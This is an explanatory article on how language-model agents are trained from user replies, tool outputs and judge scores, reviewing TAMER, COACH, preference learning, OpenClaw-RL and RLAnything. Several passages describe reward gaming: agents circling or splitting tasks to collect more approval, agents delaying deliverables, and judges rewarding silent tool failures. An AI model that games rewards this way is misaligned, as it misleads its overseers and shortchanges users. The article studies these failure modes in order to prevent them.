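# How agents learn from what follows their actions: replies, tool outputs and corrections as training signals

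## What does an agent see after it acts, and how does that differ from a reward?

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps and observes the result of each step before choosing the next. The result might be the output of a command that a coding agent ran, or a user's reply to an assistant's answer. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which each attempt receives a number, called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed several methods that also train agents on what they observe after acting, such as replies, error messages and corrections, whether or not anyone has defined a reward for these observations.

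Replies, tool outputs and corrections are useful because they accumulate wherever people use agents and often contain the reason something went wrong, which a reward does not. But they are unlabelled, many are ambiguous, and some come from people who are mistaken. Researchers still dispute how much an agent can learn from them. One small example can introduce the few terms needed to follow the dispute.

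### Actions, policies and next states

A user asks a coding agent to make an invoicing program accept dates in a second format. The agent edits `invoice.py` without opening it first, and the new code calls a function, `parse_date`, that the agent assumes is there. The project's tests run after every edit. One of them fails, and the agent receives an error trace, a printout showing where the program stopped. Line 41 calls `parse_date`, but no function of that name exists. The file has one called `read_date` instead. The agent reports the failure, and the user replies, "you should have checked the file first." The reply is an example from *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that trains agents on everyday use.

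Each edit, command or message is an action. The state is everything the agent has in front of it when it acts. For a language model, that is the text so far: the request, the agent's earlier steps and their results. The next state is what the agent observes after an action, here the error trace and, later, the user's reply. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop for tools, where a tool's output at one step becomes the observation at the next.

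Training changes the policy, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the smallest action is a token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model gives every possible next token a probability, draws one and repeats, so a single edit may take several hundred draws. Suppose that after receiving the request, the policy has a 0.8 probability of starting with an edit and a 0.2 probability of opening the file first. Learning from the episode here means changing those two probabilities.

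The agent also uses the trace in a weaker sense. With the error in its context, it will probably find the right function name and repair the edit. But this doesn't change the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, so the probabilities will be 0.8 and 0.2 again in tomorrow's session. Training has to change the weights. Lambert writes the probability of a whole run as a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, and training alters only the choices. Training can therefore make the agent more likely to open the file, though `parse_date` still won't exist.

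### Training on a reward

In standard reinforcement learning, the environment returns a new state and a reward after each action. The agent uses the state to choose its next action, while the training algorithm uses the reward to determine which actions to encourage. For language models, the reward usually comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and that model's score is the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, for instance by running tests, and returns a number as the reward.

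As Lambert points out, RLHF in its usual form has no next state. The prompt comes from a dataset, one answer ends the episode, and nothing in the answer affects the next prompt. Training therefore doesn't take into account what a real user would have written back.

With RLVR, the trainer would give the coding agent's current policy the same task several times. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and the rollouts differ because the model draws its tokens at random. Some open the file first, some edit it without looking and fail, and one or two edit it without looking but guess the right function name. When a rollout ends, the tests run once more and the attempt gets an outcome reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.

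Training uses log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of probabilities, to turn rewards into weight changes. The log-probability is 0 for a probability of 1, −0.69 for 0.5 and −4.61 for 0.01, so less likely tokens have lower values. Programmers prefer this scale because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, which is tiny for a long text, while the logarithms can be added. Differences between log-probabilities also show how many times more likely something has become. If training raises the probability of opening the file from 0.2 to 0.6, the log-probability rises by 1.10, the logarithm of 3, because the action is now three times as likely.

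Most of the algorithms in use follow what researchers call the policy gradient. In simplified notation it is

∇J(θ) = E [ Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, J(θ) for the average reward the model earns with them, and ∇J(θ) for the direction of weight change that raises this average fastest. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes that action more likely next time. Aₜ, the advantage, measures how much better the action turned out than expected. Σ sums over the steps of a rollout, and E averages over rollouts. The gradient pushes the log-probability of each action the agent took up if its advantage is positive and down if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

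The formula uses the advantage, which is the reward minus an expected value called the baseline, instead of the raw reward. A handful of rollouts gives only a noisy estimate of which actions were good, and subtracting the baseline reduces the noise without changing the estimate's average direction.

The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network to predict the expected value. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), now a common choice for RLVR, which replaces that network's prediction with the average reward of a group of rollouts on the same task. If 2 of 8 attempts at the invoicing task succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each successful attempt then has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, each failed attempt has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, and every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If all 8 attempts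 fail or all 8 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the reward gives the model nothing to learn from.

These figures follow the version in Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. The original algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would turn +0.75 and −0.25 into about +1.73 and −0.58. When all rewards are equal, the standard deviation is zero, so implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero (*OR Else*, 2026). The advantages are still zero in that case.

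The weakness is that every token in an attempt gets the same value. In a failed attempt, the blind edit gets −0.25, and so does the sentence in which the agent correctly described the failure to the user. In a lucky attempt, the blind edit gets +0.75. Such mistakes tend to cancel when averaged over many rollouts, because if opening the file helps, it will appear more often among the successes than among the failures. But this averaging takes a lot of data. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question, and Lambert notes that the estimates are noisier where rewards are sparse.

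Hübotter and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward, which they call an information bottleneck because a pass-or-fail result amounts to one bit per attempt, however long the attempt was. GRPO also has to compare several attempts that start from the same point. This is practical with a test suite, which can be rerun, but a conversation with a user happens only once.

Most of these algorithms use two safeguards, which also appear in the methods that learn from observations. One is clipping: once a round of updates has moved a token's probability in the intended direction by more than a set fraction, commonly about 20 per cent, the algorithm stops pushing it further that way until the next round.

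The other rests on the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(i) · log( p(i) / q(i) )

The KL divergence of p from q is the average difference between the log-probabilities under p and under q, taken over tokens drawn from p. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose training has moved the coding agent from 0.8 for editing and 0.2 for opening the file to 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.4 · log(0.5) + 0.6 · log(3), or about 0.38. Reversing the order gives about 0.33, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and papers have to state which order they use.

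In RLHF, trainers subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. Lambert reports that the penalty has become less common with RLVR and that many trainers switch it off. Methods that learn from corrections use the divergence to compare a model's predictions with and without the correction in its prompt.

### What the next state contains

The failed attempt at the invoicing task gets an outcome reward of 0, but the next states contain a line number, the name of a missing function and advice about how to work. Wang and colleagues use the term "next-state signal" for the information in the next state about how good the preceding action was or how it should have differed.

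What there is to work with depends on where the agent operates. Wang and colleagues cover five settings:

- In conversation with a personal assistant, the next state is the user's response or the result of a tool that the assistant called.
- In a terminal, it is the printed output and error messages of a command, along with its exit code, a number that shows whether the program ended normally.
- For an agent that operates a screen, it is the change in what the screen displays and any progress on the task.
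- In software repair, it is the verdicts of the tests, the list of changed lines and the output of a linter, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code.
- For an agent that calls outside functions, it is the values they return or the error traces they produce.

Some of what an agent sees after it acts is nearly a reward already. A test verdict converts directly to 1 or 0, although a successful exit code shows only that a program finished without reporting an error, and the program may still have produced the wrong invoice. A user's reply or a changed screen needs interpreting, usually by another model, called a judge, that reads the action together with the next state and returns a score.

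Wang and colleagues split the information in a next state into two kinds. An evaluative signal shows how well the action worked, and can usually be expressed as a single number, which in their system is +1, −1 or 0. A directive signal shows how the action should have been different. Nearly every next state can be scored, but only some contain a usable correction. Unlike a score, a correction can apply to particular words in the agent's output.

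Textbooks on reinforcement learning have long drawn a similar distinction, between evaluative and instructive feedback. Purely evaluative feedback indicates how good an action was, but not whether a better one was available. Purely instructive feedback gives the correct action regardless of what the learner did, and it is the basis of supervised learning, in which a model imitates worked examples. The user's remark in the coding example falls between the two and could usefully be called "directive". It depends on what the agent did, since an agent that had opened the file would not have received it. It also points towards a better action but doesn't provide a correct edit to copy, so someone or something has to work out from seven words which tokens were wrong.

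The following table sorts six next states, using the scoring rules that Wang and colleagues wrote for their judge and the examples they discuss.

| Next state | Evaluative signal | Directive signal |
|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, looks good" | Positive | None |
| A test passes | Positive | None |
| An error trace points to line 41 | Negative | Yes: the place and the missing function |
| The user repeats the request | Negative | None, unless the new wording adds something |
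| The user changes the subject | Neutral | None |
| "You should have checked the file first" | Negative | Yes: open the file before editing |

A change of subject is the least reliable of these signals. The scoring rules count a user moving on as a sign of success and an unrelated follow-up as neutral, but the two can look the same in practice. A user may write about something else next because they are satisfied with the invoicing program or because they have given up on it.

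The two directive entries differ in how widely their lessons apply. A model could learn from the error trace to call `read_date` in this file, which is correct but of little use anywhere else. It could learn from the user's remark to open files before editing them, which would help in thousands of other tasks but would waste a step when the agent already knows the file.

The user's reply also arrives late. Wang and colleagues' scheme assigns each next state to the turn just before it, so the error trace is correctly assigned to the edit. But the user's reply is assigned to the agent's accurate report of the failure, although the user was complaining about the action one turn earlier.

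## What did earlier work with human trainers find?

Researchers trained agents on people's reactions well before language models, mostly in small games and on robots. A person watched the agent and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval, and the algorithm learned from the key presses. Researchers disagreed about what a key press means. Some treated it as a reward, which the agent should collect as much of as it can. Others treated it as a comment on what the agent is doing now, which indicates whether to do more or less of it but is not itself something to maximize. According to *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), the first systems used people's reactions directly as reward, and later work found it more efficient to use them as information about the policy.

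### Why approval fails as a reward

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict the trainer's reaction. Its model, Ĥ(s, a), estimates how the trainer would react to action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. If the trainer then reacts with a value h, the algorithm adjusts the model to shrink the error, h − Ĥ(s, a). If the trainer does nothing, the model doesn't change, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.

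TAMER considers only the trainer's next reaction, not later ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm has to work out which of many earlier actions earned a late reward. Knox and Stone argued that an attentive trainer has already worked this out. Someone who sees a Tetris piece land badly foresees the trouble and disapproves at once, so the reaction is a label on that one action. The reaction still comes after a short delay, which TAMER handles in fast tasks by dividing credit for each reaction among the actions of the preceding fraction of a second.

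Nine people trained Tetris agents this way without being told how the algorithm worked. Knox and Stone told them to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. By the third game, their agents cleared 66 lines on average. The strongest automatic methods eventually cleared several hundred thousand lines a game, but they needed thousands of games and made no progress in at least the first hundred. Most of the human trainers stopped reacting by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

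An agent that maximises the sum of future human approval can earn more by putting off the end of its task. Reinforcement learning normally weighs future rewards with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ of its value. TAMER in effect sets γ to 0, but tasks that end at a goal conventionally use 1, which allows this problem to arise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, illustrate it with a dog whose owner gives it a biscuit for each step along the path to the house. Suppose the house is four steps away and steps backwards earn nothing. A dog that walks straight in gets four biscuits and the session ends, while a dog that keeps stepping forwards and backwards gets a biscuit every second step for as long as it likes. A bigger prize at the door doesn't solve the problem,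 because the dog can still come out ahead by going back and forth for longer.

Discounting helps only if it is severe. At γ = 0.99, circling is worth about 50 biscuits and going in is worth just under 4. At γ = 0.7, circling is worth 2.0 and going in 2.5, so the dog goes in.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone showed that real trainers create this trap. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more approval than disapproval overall, including several whose Tetris agents could barely play. Knox and Stone then took models that predicted the reactions of 19 people who had taught a simulated car to climb a hill, and used the predictions as an ordinary reward. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result. The agents collected more predicted approval as they got worse at the task.

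Those 19 people had trained TAMER agents, and might have reacted differently to an agent that looked ahead. So in a second experiment, 42 people each trained an agent in a small maze, with the agent using one of five discount factors (γ). Success fell steadily as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained a loop with a positive total reward.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people create such loops knowingly. They asked 39 people to react to single steps by cartoon dogs, and also asked which mixtures of scolding and treats a dog would accept. Judged by those answers, 36 of them had given feedback that a treat-maximising dog could exploit. But participants didn't all use feedback to mark steps as right or wrong either. One group of 15 rewarded steps in the right direction and punished the others. Another group of 16 tended to reward any step onto the path, even one leading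 away from the house, which neither theory had predicted.

Changing the task so that it doesn't end at the goal can also help, because reaching the goal no longer cuts off future approval. In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found that this change reduced the problem and sometimes solved it. The problem returned in further studies in the same article when the algorithm updated its estimates for nearby states more often than for distant ones.

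### Approval as a comment on current behaviour

TAMER assumes that a trainer would react to the same action the same way at any stage of training. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption by having online workers train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The workers reacted to each step with a slider from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, each group saw the dog do one of three things: cross the green squares, take a safe detour or take the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

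The workers' reactions to the first step of that round depended on how they had seen the dog behave before. The average reaction was +9.8 for the dog that used to cross the green squares, −18.3 for the dog that had always taken the detour, and −10.8 for the dog that used to take the shortest route. An algorithm that treats reactions as fixed labels would therefore have contradictory labels for the same step.

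MacGlashan and colleagues argued that feedback of this kind behaves like an advantage. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The detour then has an advantage of about +6 for a dog that nearly always crosses the green squares, and about −4 for a dog that nearly always takes the shortest route. This account only partly fits the experiment. When a dog repeats its usual detour, it does no better or worse than expected, so the advantage is zero, yet the workers punished it. They may have been reacting to the lack of progress.

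If a reaction is already an advantage, the algorithm needs no model of reward. Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the trainer's feedback f straight into the policy gradient:

Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each change. Suppose the coding agent opens the file first with probability 0.2, and a single weight θ controls this choice through p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). The weight is then −1.39, and the gradient for opening the file is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With α = 0.5, if the agent opens the file and the trainer gives +1, the weight rises by 0.4 and the probability rises to 0.27. Feedback of +4 would instead raise the probability to 0.55, and no feedback would leave it at 0.2.

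The two readings lead to different behaviour when trainers give less praise. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to teach a robot to stay still near a ball, by giving it a rapid series of rewards, and then to drive towards a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still. When they rewarded it once for this, it drove off, because one reward was less than TAMER had predicted and so lowered its estimate for staying. With COACH, any positive feedback strengthens the action, so trainers can praise less as the agent improves.

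COACH taught the robot five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER succeeded only on the three simpler ones. This is weak evidence that ordinary users could do the same, because the trainer was a co-author who knew which teaching strategies COACH supports. The mathematical guarantee is also narrower than COACH's name suggests, because it requires feedback that matches the true advantage or a related value, and a trainer can only guess at the policy by watching. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) later found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally even under advantage feedback, and proved that a modified version converges.

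A more cautious form of the same idea treats each reaction as uncertain evidence. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues assume that a trainer's "right" or "wrong" is correct with a probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action in a given state, then the probability that the action is right is

Cᴬ / (Cᴬ + (1 − C)ᴬ), with A = Δ

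With C = 0.8, one "right" gives 0.8, two give 0.94, and a "right" and a "wrong" cancel out, giving 0.5. The full method also uses labels on the other actions in that state, and multiplies the result by the agent's own estimate, based on environmental reward, of which action is best.

Griffith and colleagues compared this with adding approval to the reward, in tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. When every action received a correct label, their method scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, against 0.54 and 0.11 for added reward, where 0 means no gain over learning without a teacher. But the teacher was a program that labelled actions from a fixed answer key, so the comparison doesn't show how either method handles teachers who raise their standards as the agent improves, as the workers in the dog experiment did. COACH was designed for such teachers.

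### Corrections and interventions

All of these methods use evaluative signals. Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar developed a directive alternative, also called COACH, which stands for "COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans". The person says "more" or "less" about a continuous action, such as how hard to accelerate. The algorithm adjusts the agent's action by a step in that direction and trains the policy to produce the adjusted action. For example, if the agent accelerated at 0.3 and the person says "more", a step of 0.2 makes the new target in that state 0.5. The original version also predicts the person's advice and uses the prediction to adjust the step size, as *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes.

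*Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues, 2018) extended this to a racing game in which the agent sees only the screen. After about 75 minutes of corrections from one experienced teacher, the agent averaged 903 points, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. Ten other people had five minutes' practice each, and their agents also learned faster than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained on the game's own reward.

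They also used a simulated teacher to test how much it helps to store corrections and train on them repeatedly. Agents trained this way learned more, even with 20 per cent of the corrections wrong, than agents that used perfect corrections mainly once. A stored correction can still be useful after the policy has changed because it specifies a target action, whereas a stored "good" may not be if it meant "better than what you were doing last week".

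In an intervention, a person takes the controls when something is going wrong, and the agent trains to imitate what the person did from there. This gives the agent a complete action, not just a direction, for a situation that its own mistakes produced. But the person has to be able to perform the task, and Knox and Stone point out that people can often judge behaviour they couldn't produce themselves, such as flying a helicopter.

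### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, returned to the idea of a reward, but stopped asking people to react to each action. Their system shows a person two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and asks which is better. A reward model, r̂, learns to predict the answers:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ r̂₁) / (exp(Σ r̂₁) + exp(Σ r̂₂))

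The predicted rewards are summed over the steps of each clip. If the two sums are equal, the predicted probability that the trainer prefers either clip is 0.5. If one sum is higher by 2, the probability for that clip is 0.88. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the predicted reward over the long run, an approach that had failed with raw approval.

Comparing pairs of clips and removing early endings avoid much of the earlier trouble. A person who likes everything still has to choose between two clips, and adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change the predicted choice. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks because an ending can reveal the goal, and this also stopped agents from gaining by putting off the end.

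In eight tasks, simulated robots trained with 700 comparisons from people nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained to play Atari games with 5,500 comparisons had more mixed results, and in one game the agent never got past the first level. People spent 30 minutes to 5 hours on each task. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in under an hour, though nobody had written a reward for backflips.

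The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the game's reward, and its training clips didn't cover the agents' later behaviour.

### What carries over to language-model agents

Comparisons became the basis of RLHF. Some systems now again treat feedback as an advantage, putting a judge's score directly into the policy gradient. The circling problem is still a reason to be careful about summing such scores. If an agent earned +1 for every "thanks" in a conversation, it could earn more by splitting one job into ten.

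Feedback depends on the agent's current behaviour, which matters for anyone training on old conversation logs. A user who praised last year's model for finding the right file may simply expect this year's model to find it, and the old praise doesn't show whether finding the file is better than what the new model usually does.

TAMER's argument for ignoring future feedback is harder to apply to agents that learn from their users. It depends on a trainer who watches every action and understands its consequences. The user of a coding agent may see only the final report, and may thank the agent for an edit that breaks something a week later. The trainers in these experiments were also trying to teach the agent, while most users are trying to finish a task.

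Policy shaping counts the reactions to each action in a given state. In conversation these counts stay small, because the same state almost never occurs twice and each action gets at most one reaction. Corrective advice tells the agent to increase or decrease an action, so it relies on actions that vary along a scale, and tokens do not.

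## How is a reply or a tool output turned into a score?

In the experiments with human trainers, the trainer pressed a key or moved a slider, so the reactions were already numbers. Users of an agent write sentences, and tools return text or a changed screen, so a judge has to turn these into numbers before a policy gradient can use them. Wang and colleagues published the instructions they wrote for the judge in OpenClaw-RL.

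### The judge's instructions

For each turn of a conversation, the judge receives the agent's output and the next state, with a label that shows whether the next state came from a user or a tool. It decides whether the next state is progress, a request for a correction or something ambiguous, and then votes:

- +1 if the user moves on or says thanks, or if a tool returns a result without an error.
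- −1 if the user asks the agent to redo or change something, or repeats the request in other words, or if the agent's action caused an error.
- 0 if the next state doesn't show whether the action worked.

The judge's instructions require it to count every request for a change as a failure, rather than "a neutral new instruction", and every error-free tool result as a success.

The judge is a language model that samples its words at random, so it may vote differently if it reads the same turn again. The system can collect several votes and use the majority as the reward. If each vote is right with probability 0.7 and the errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability 0.78. But the votes all come from one model with the same instructions, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and extra votes can't correct a bad rule in those instructions. Wang and colleagues use three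 votes for agents that operate a screen and one vote for terminals, software repair and tool calls.

### Where the rules give the wrong score

Suppose the user of the invoicing program asks for dates with the day first. The agent does this correctly, and the user replies, "actually, put the year first." The rules count this reply as a change request, so the agent gets −1 for doing what the user asked. The judge can't detect the error because, in the version for personal assistants, its input doesn't include the user's original request or any earlier turn.

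A finished draft gives a user more to change their mind about than a vague answer does, so training under this rule could favour agents that put off delivering anything. If users changed their minds equally often whatever the agent did, these wrong scores would slow learning but not bias it.

Tool calls have the opposite problem, because a mistaken action can earn +1. If the agent opens last year's copy of `invoice.py` by mistake, the tool returns the file without an error and the agent gets +1. Even the blind edit could earn +1 if the agent had to run the tests as a separate step. The next state after the edit would then be a message that the file was saved, and the error trace would arrive one step later and count against the harmless decision to run the tests.

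Models often miss tool failures that produce no error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes 1,920 trials in which researchers planted faults in the tools that six models were using. The models treated a fault as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8 per cent when it returned a well-formed wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 per cent of trials without a fault. These models were acting as agents, but a judge reads the same kind of output, and OpenClaw-RL instructs its judge to reward output that contains no error.

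Judges that see the whole task make similar mistakes. *OSReward* (2026) collects screen-control attempts with human verdicts. In one attempt, the agent entered a plausible formula in a spreadsheet and saved the file, but the formula returned zero even though the source data on the screen were plainly not zero.

The system judges the user's reaction to each turn from the request that follows it, so the last turn of a session gets no score, whether the user gave up or left satisfied. If disappointed users leave without replying more often than satisfied ones, the scores will make the agent look better than it is.

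More context would help with some of these cases. For agents that solve mathematics problems with tools, Wang and colleagues' judge also receives the problem and all the earlier steps, and must output either +1 or −1. Such a judge could at least detect when a call ran without an error but was irrelevant to the problem.

### One answer per prompt

GRPO needs several attempts to compare, but a live conversation provides only one. Generating more answers to the same message wouldn't help, because nobody would reply to them. With a single attempt, the average reward equals that attempt's reward, so subtracting it always gives an advantage of zero. Wang and colleagues therefore use the score itself as the advantage. Every token of the answer then gets +1 or −1, and a score of 0 has no effect.

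COACH treated human feedback the same way, on the theory that trainers already compare the agent with its usual behaviour. The judge's rules contain no such comparison. If an agent satisfies its user in 80 per cent of turns, its average score is 0.6. Without a baseline, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so most updates reinforce what the agent already does. Subtracting the average would change these values to +0.4 and −1.6, giving more weight to the failures, which are rarer and more informative. Omitting the baseline adds only noise, but the noise matters here because OpenClaw-RL updates the model after only 16 samples. A running average of recent scores could serve as a baseline, though it would mix easy requests with hard ones.

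### Adding step scores to the outcome

Long tasks with a checkable result offer both kinds of reward. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, describe screen-control tasks of 50 to 200 steps with a single reward at the end. OpenClaw-RL adds the judge's votes to that reward, a method it takes from an earlier system by some of the same researchers, which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe in *RLAnything*. The reward for step t is

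Rₜ = o + (1/m) · Σ rᵢ

Here o is the outcome of the whole rollout, m is the number of votes on step t, and rᵢ is one vote. In RLAnything, o is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The formula averages the votes instead of taking the majority, so a split vote counts for less than a unanimous one.

To compute a step's advantage, the algorithm takes the step's score, subtracts the mean score of steps at the same position in other rollouts of the same task, and divides by their standard deviation. Ideally it would compare actions taken in the same situation, but Wang, Chen and colleagues found that terminal states are hard to group, so they use the step number instead.

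The following table shows two rollouts of the invoicing task, with three votes on each step. In the first pair of result columns, rollout A passes the tests and rollout B fails them. In the second pair, both rollouts fail.

| Step | Action | Average vote | Reward, A passes | Advantage, A passes | Reward, both fail | Advantage, both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Opens the file | +1 | 2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
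| A2 | Makes a correct edit | +1 | 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | Rewrites unrelated code | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| B1 | Edits without opening the file | −0.33 | −1.33 | −1 | −1.33 | −1 |
| B2 | Opens the file | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B3 | Reports that the tests fail | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

With only two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference between their scores into advantages of +1 and −1. Both systems use eight rollouts, so scores further from the group average still get larger advantages.

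When A passes, the outcome alone would give +1 to every step in A and −1 to every step in B. The votes remove the undeserved credit for rewriting unrelated code and the undeserved blame for an accurate report. They don't help step B2, a sensible action, because the algorithm compares it with A's correct edit, which also came second. When both rollouts fail, the outcome alone gives no signal, but the votes still separate good steps from bad ones at positions 1 and 3.

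The formula also limits the damage a bad judge can do. With these values, steps in a successful rollout can't score below 0 and steps in a failed one can't score above 0, so the judge can't overturn the test result. Because the algorithm doesn't add up the scores of later steps, an agent can't raise its score by going in circles, as the treat-maximising dog could.

Other combinations avoid comparing steps by number. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, keep the ordinary outcome advantage and add a second one, for which they standardise the step scores across all steps of all rollouts:

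A = A(outcome) + α · A(step)

Applied to the votes in the table, with A passing and α = 0.5, this gives −1.48 for the blind edit and −0.66 for B's decision to open the file. The good step is still penalized for the failure, but less than half as much as the bad one. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious method, which adds twice the average step score to a score for the whole rollout and gives every step the same advantage. This method can't single out a bad step, but a wrong label on one step does little harm.

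Wang, Chen and colleagues compared training on both rewards with training on the outcome alone. After 250 updates, an agent that called tools scored 0.25 with both and 0.19 with the outcome alone on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so the gain was about two problems. After 120 updates, a screen-control agent scored 0.33 with both and 0.31 with the outcome alone, on tasks it had trained on. When Wan and colleagues repeated their own screen-control training on smaller sets of tasks, the results had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the screen-control agent's 2-point gain may be chance.

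Running the judge takes a lot of compute. In the screen-control experiment, each update needed up to 5,760 judgements, based on 8 tasks with 8 rollouts each, up to 30 steps per rollout and 3 votes per step.

### Training the judge along with the agent

RLAnything also trains the judge using the same rollouts as the agent. The reward for each vote is the step's reward multiplied by the vote, Rₜ · rᵢ, and the algorithm then compares the votes on that step with each other.

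Suppose a step in a failed rollout gets two votes of +1 and one of −1. The step's reward is −1 for the failure plus the mean vote of 0.33, or −0.67. Each positive vote therefore scores −0.67 and the negative vote scores +0.67, so training moves the judge towards the negative vote, even though it was in the minority. In a successful rollout, the same votes would give the step a reward of 1.33, and training would move the judge towards the positive votes. If all three votes agree, the judge learns nothing from the step because they all get the same score.

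Where the judge was undecided about a step, it in effect learns to score the step by the eventual outcome. A good step in a failed attempt can therefore get too low a score, although such errors tend to cancel over many rollouts. Giving the votes four times as much weight in the judge's training made it better at assessing individual steps and worse at predicting outcomes.

Wang, Xie and colleagues added the parts of their system one at a time. In the last stage, a language model also rewrote tasks that the agent nearly always passed or nearly always failed. AlfWorld is a text game about household chores.

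| Success rate (%) | Screen control | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4 | 39.0 |
| Outcome and votes, fixed judge | 48.3 | 51.1 |
| Judge trained as well | 49.6 | 55.6 |
| Tasks adjusted as well | 52.1 | 60.2 |

Training the judge added 1.3 points in screen control and 4.5 in AlfWorld, but only 0.2 on kinds of screen-control tasks left out of the training.

The judges' accuracy rose from 86.0 to 91.3 per cent on screen-control steps, and from 47.0 to 56.4 per cent in AlfWorld. But the "correct" labels came from a larger model's majority vote, so these figures measure agreement with another judge. The AlfWorld judge at first matched those labels less than half the time, and the agent still improved, probably because it learned mostly from the outcome reward.

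In screen control, Wang, Xie and colleagues also trained an agent on the improved judge's votes alone, and it did better than one trained on outcomes alone. Training on votes alone would be useful for tasks that have no test for success. But the judge had earlier learned from such tests, so the agent still learned from them indirectly.

### How accurate are the judges?

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest comparison with human labels on tool use. Experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 rollouts as +1, 0 or −1, and two experts working separately agreed on 89.1 per cent of the steps. Once an agent made a mistake, the experts also labelled every later step that depended on it as −1 until the agent corrected it.

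The best of the 20 models Fan and colleagues tested, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched 81.6 per cent of the labels. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the small model that serves as the judge for OpenClaw-RL's personal assistants, matched 60.0 per cent. The reported shares of correct steps imply that a judge that always answered +1 would match about 63 per cent. The small model's job in OpenClaw-RL differs from this test because it reads one reply at a time, and a blunt complaint is easier to score than a step in a long research task. Training a small judge on 800 of the labelled rollouts raised its accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3 to 74.6 per cent.

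The judges that Fan and colleagues examined closely voted +1 too often and had most trouble with neutral steps, whose value often becomes clear only later. Finding the first mistake in a rollout was even harder. The best model found it 65.8 per cent of the time, and accuracy was lower in long rollouts. On part of a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, GPT-4o, an older model, named the responsible agent in 59.8 per cent of cases but the decisive step in only 6.9 per cent, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

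Results for screen control depend heavily on how researchers measure them. GPT-5 correctly judged 77.7 per cent of the 346 key actions that people labelled for *CUARewardBench* (2025). With different instructions, its overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 74.9 per cent, but it approved 14 per cent of the bad actions instead of 38 per cent, and 65 per cent of the good ones instead of 92 per cent.

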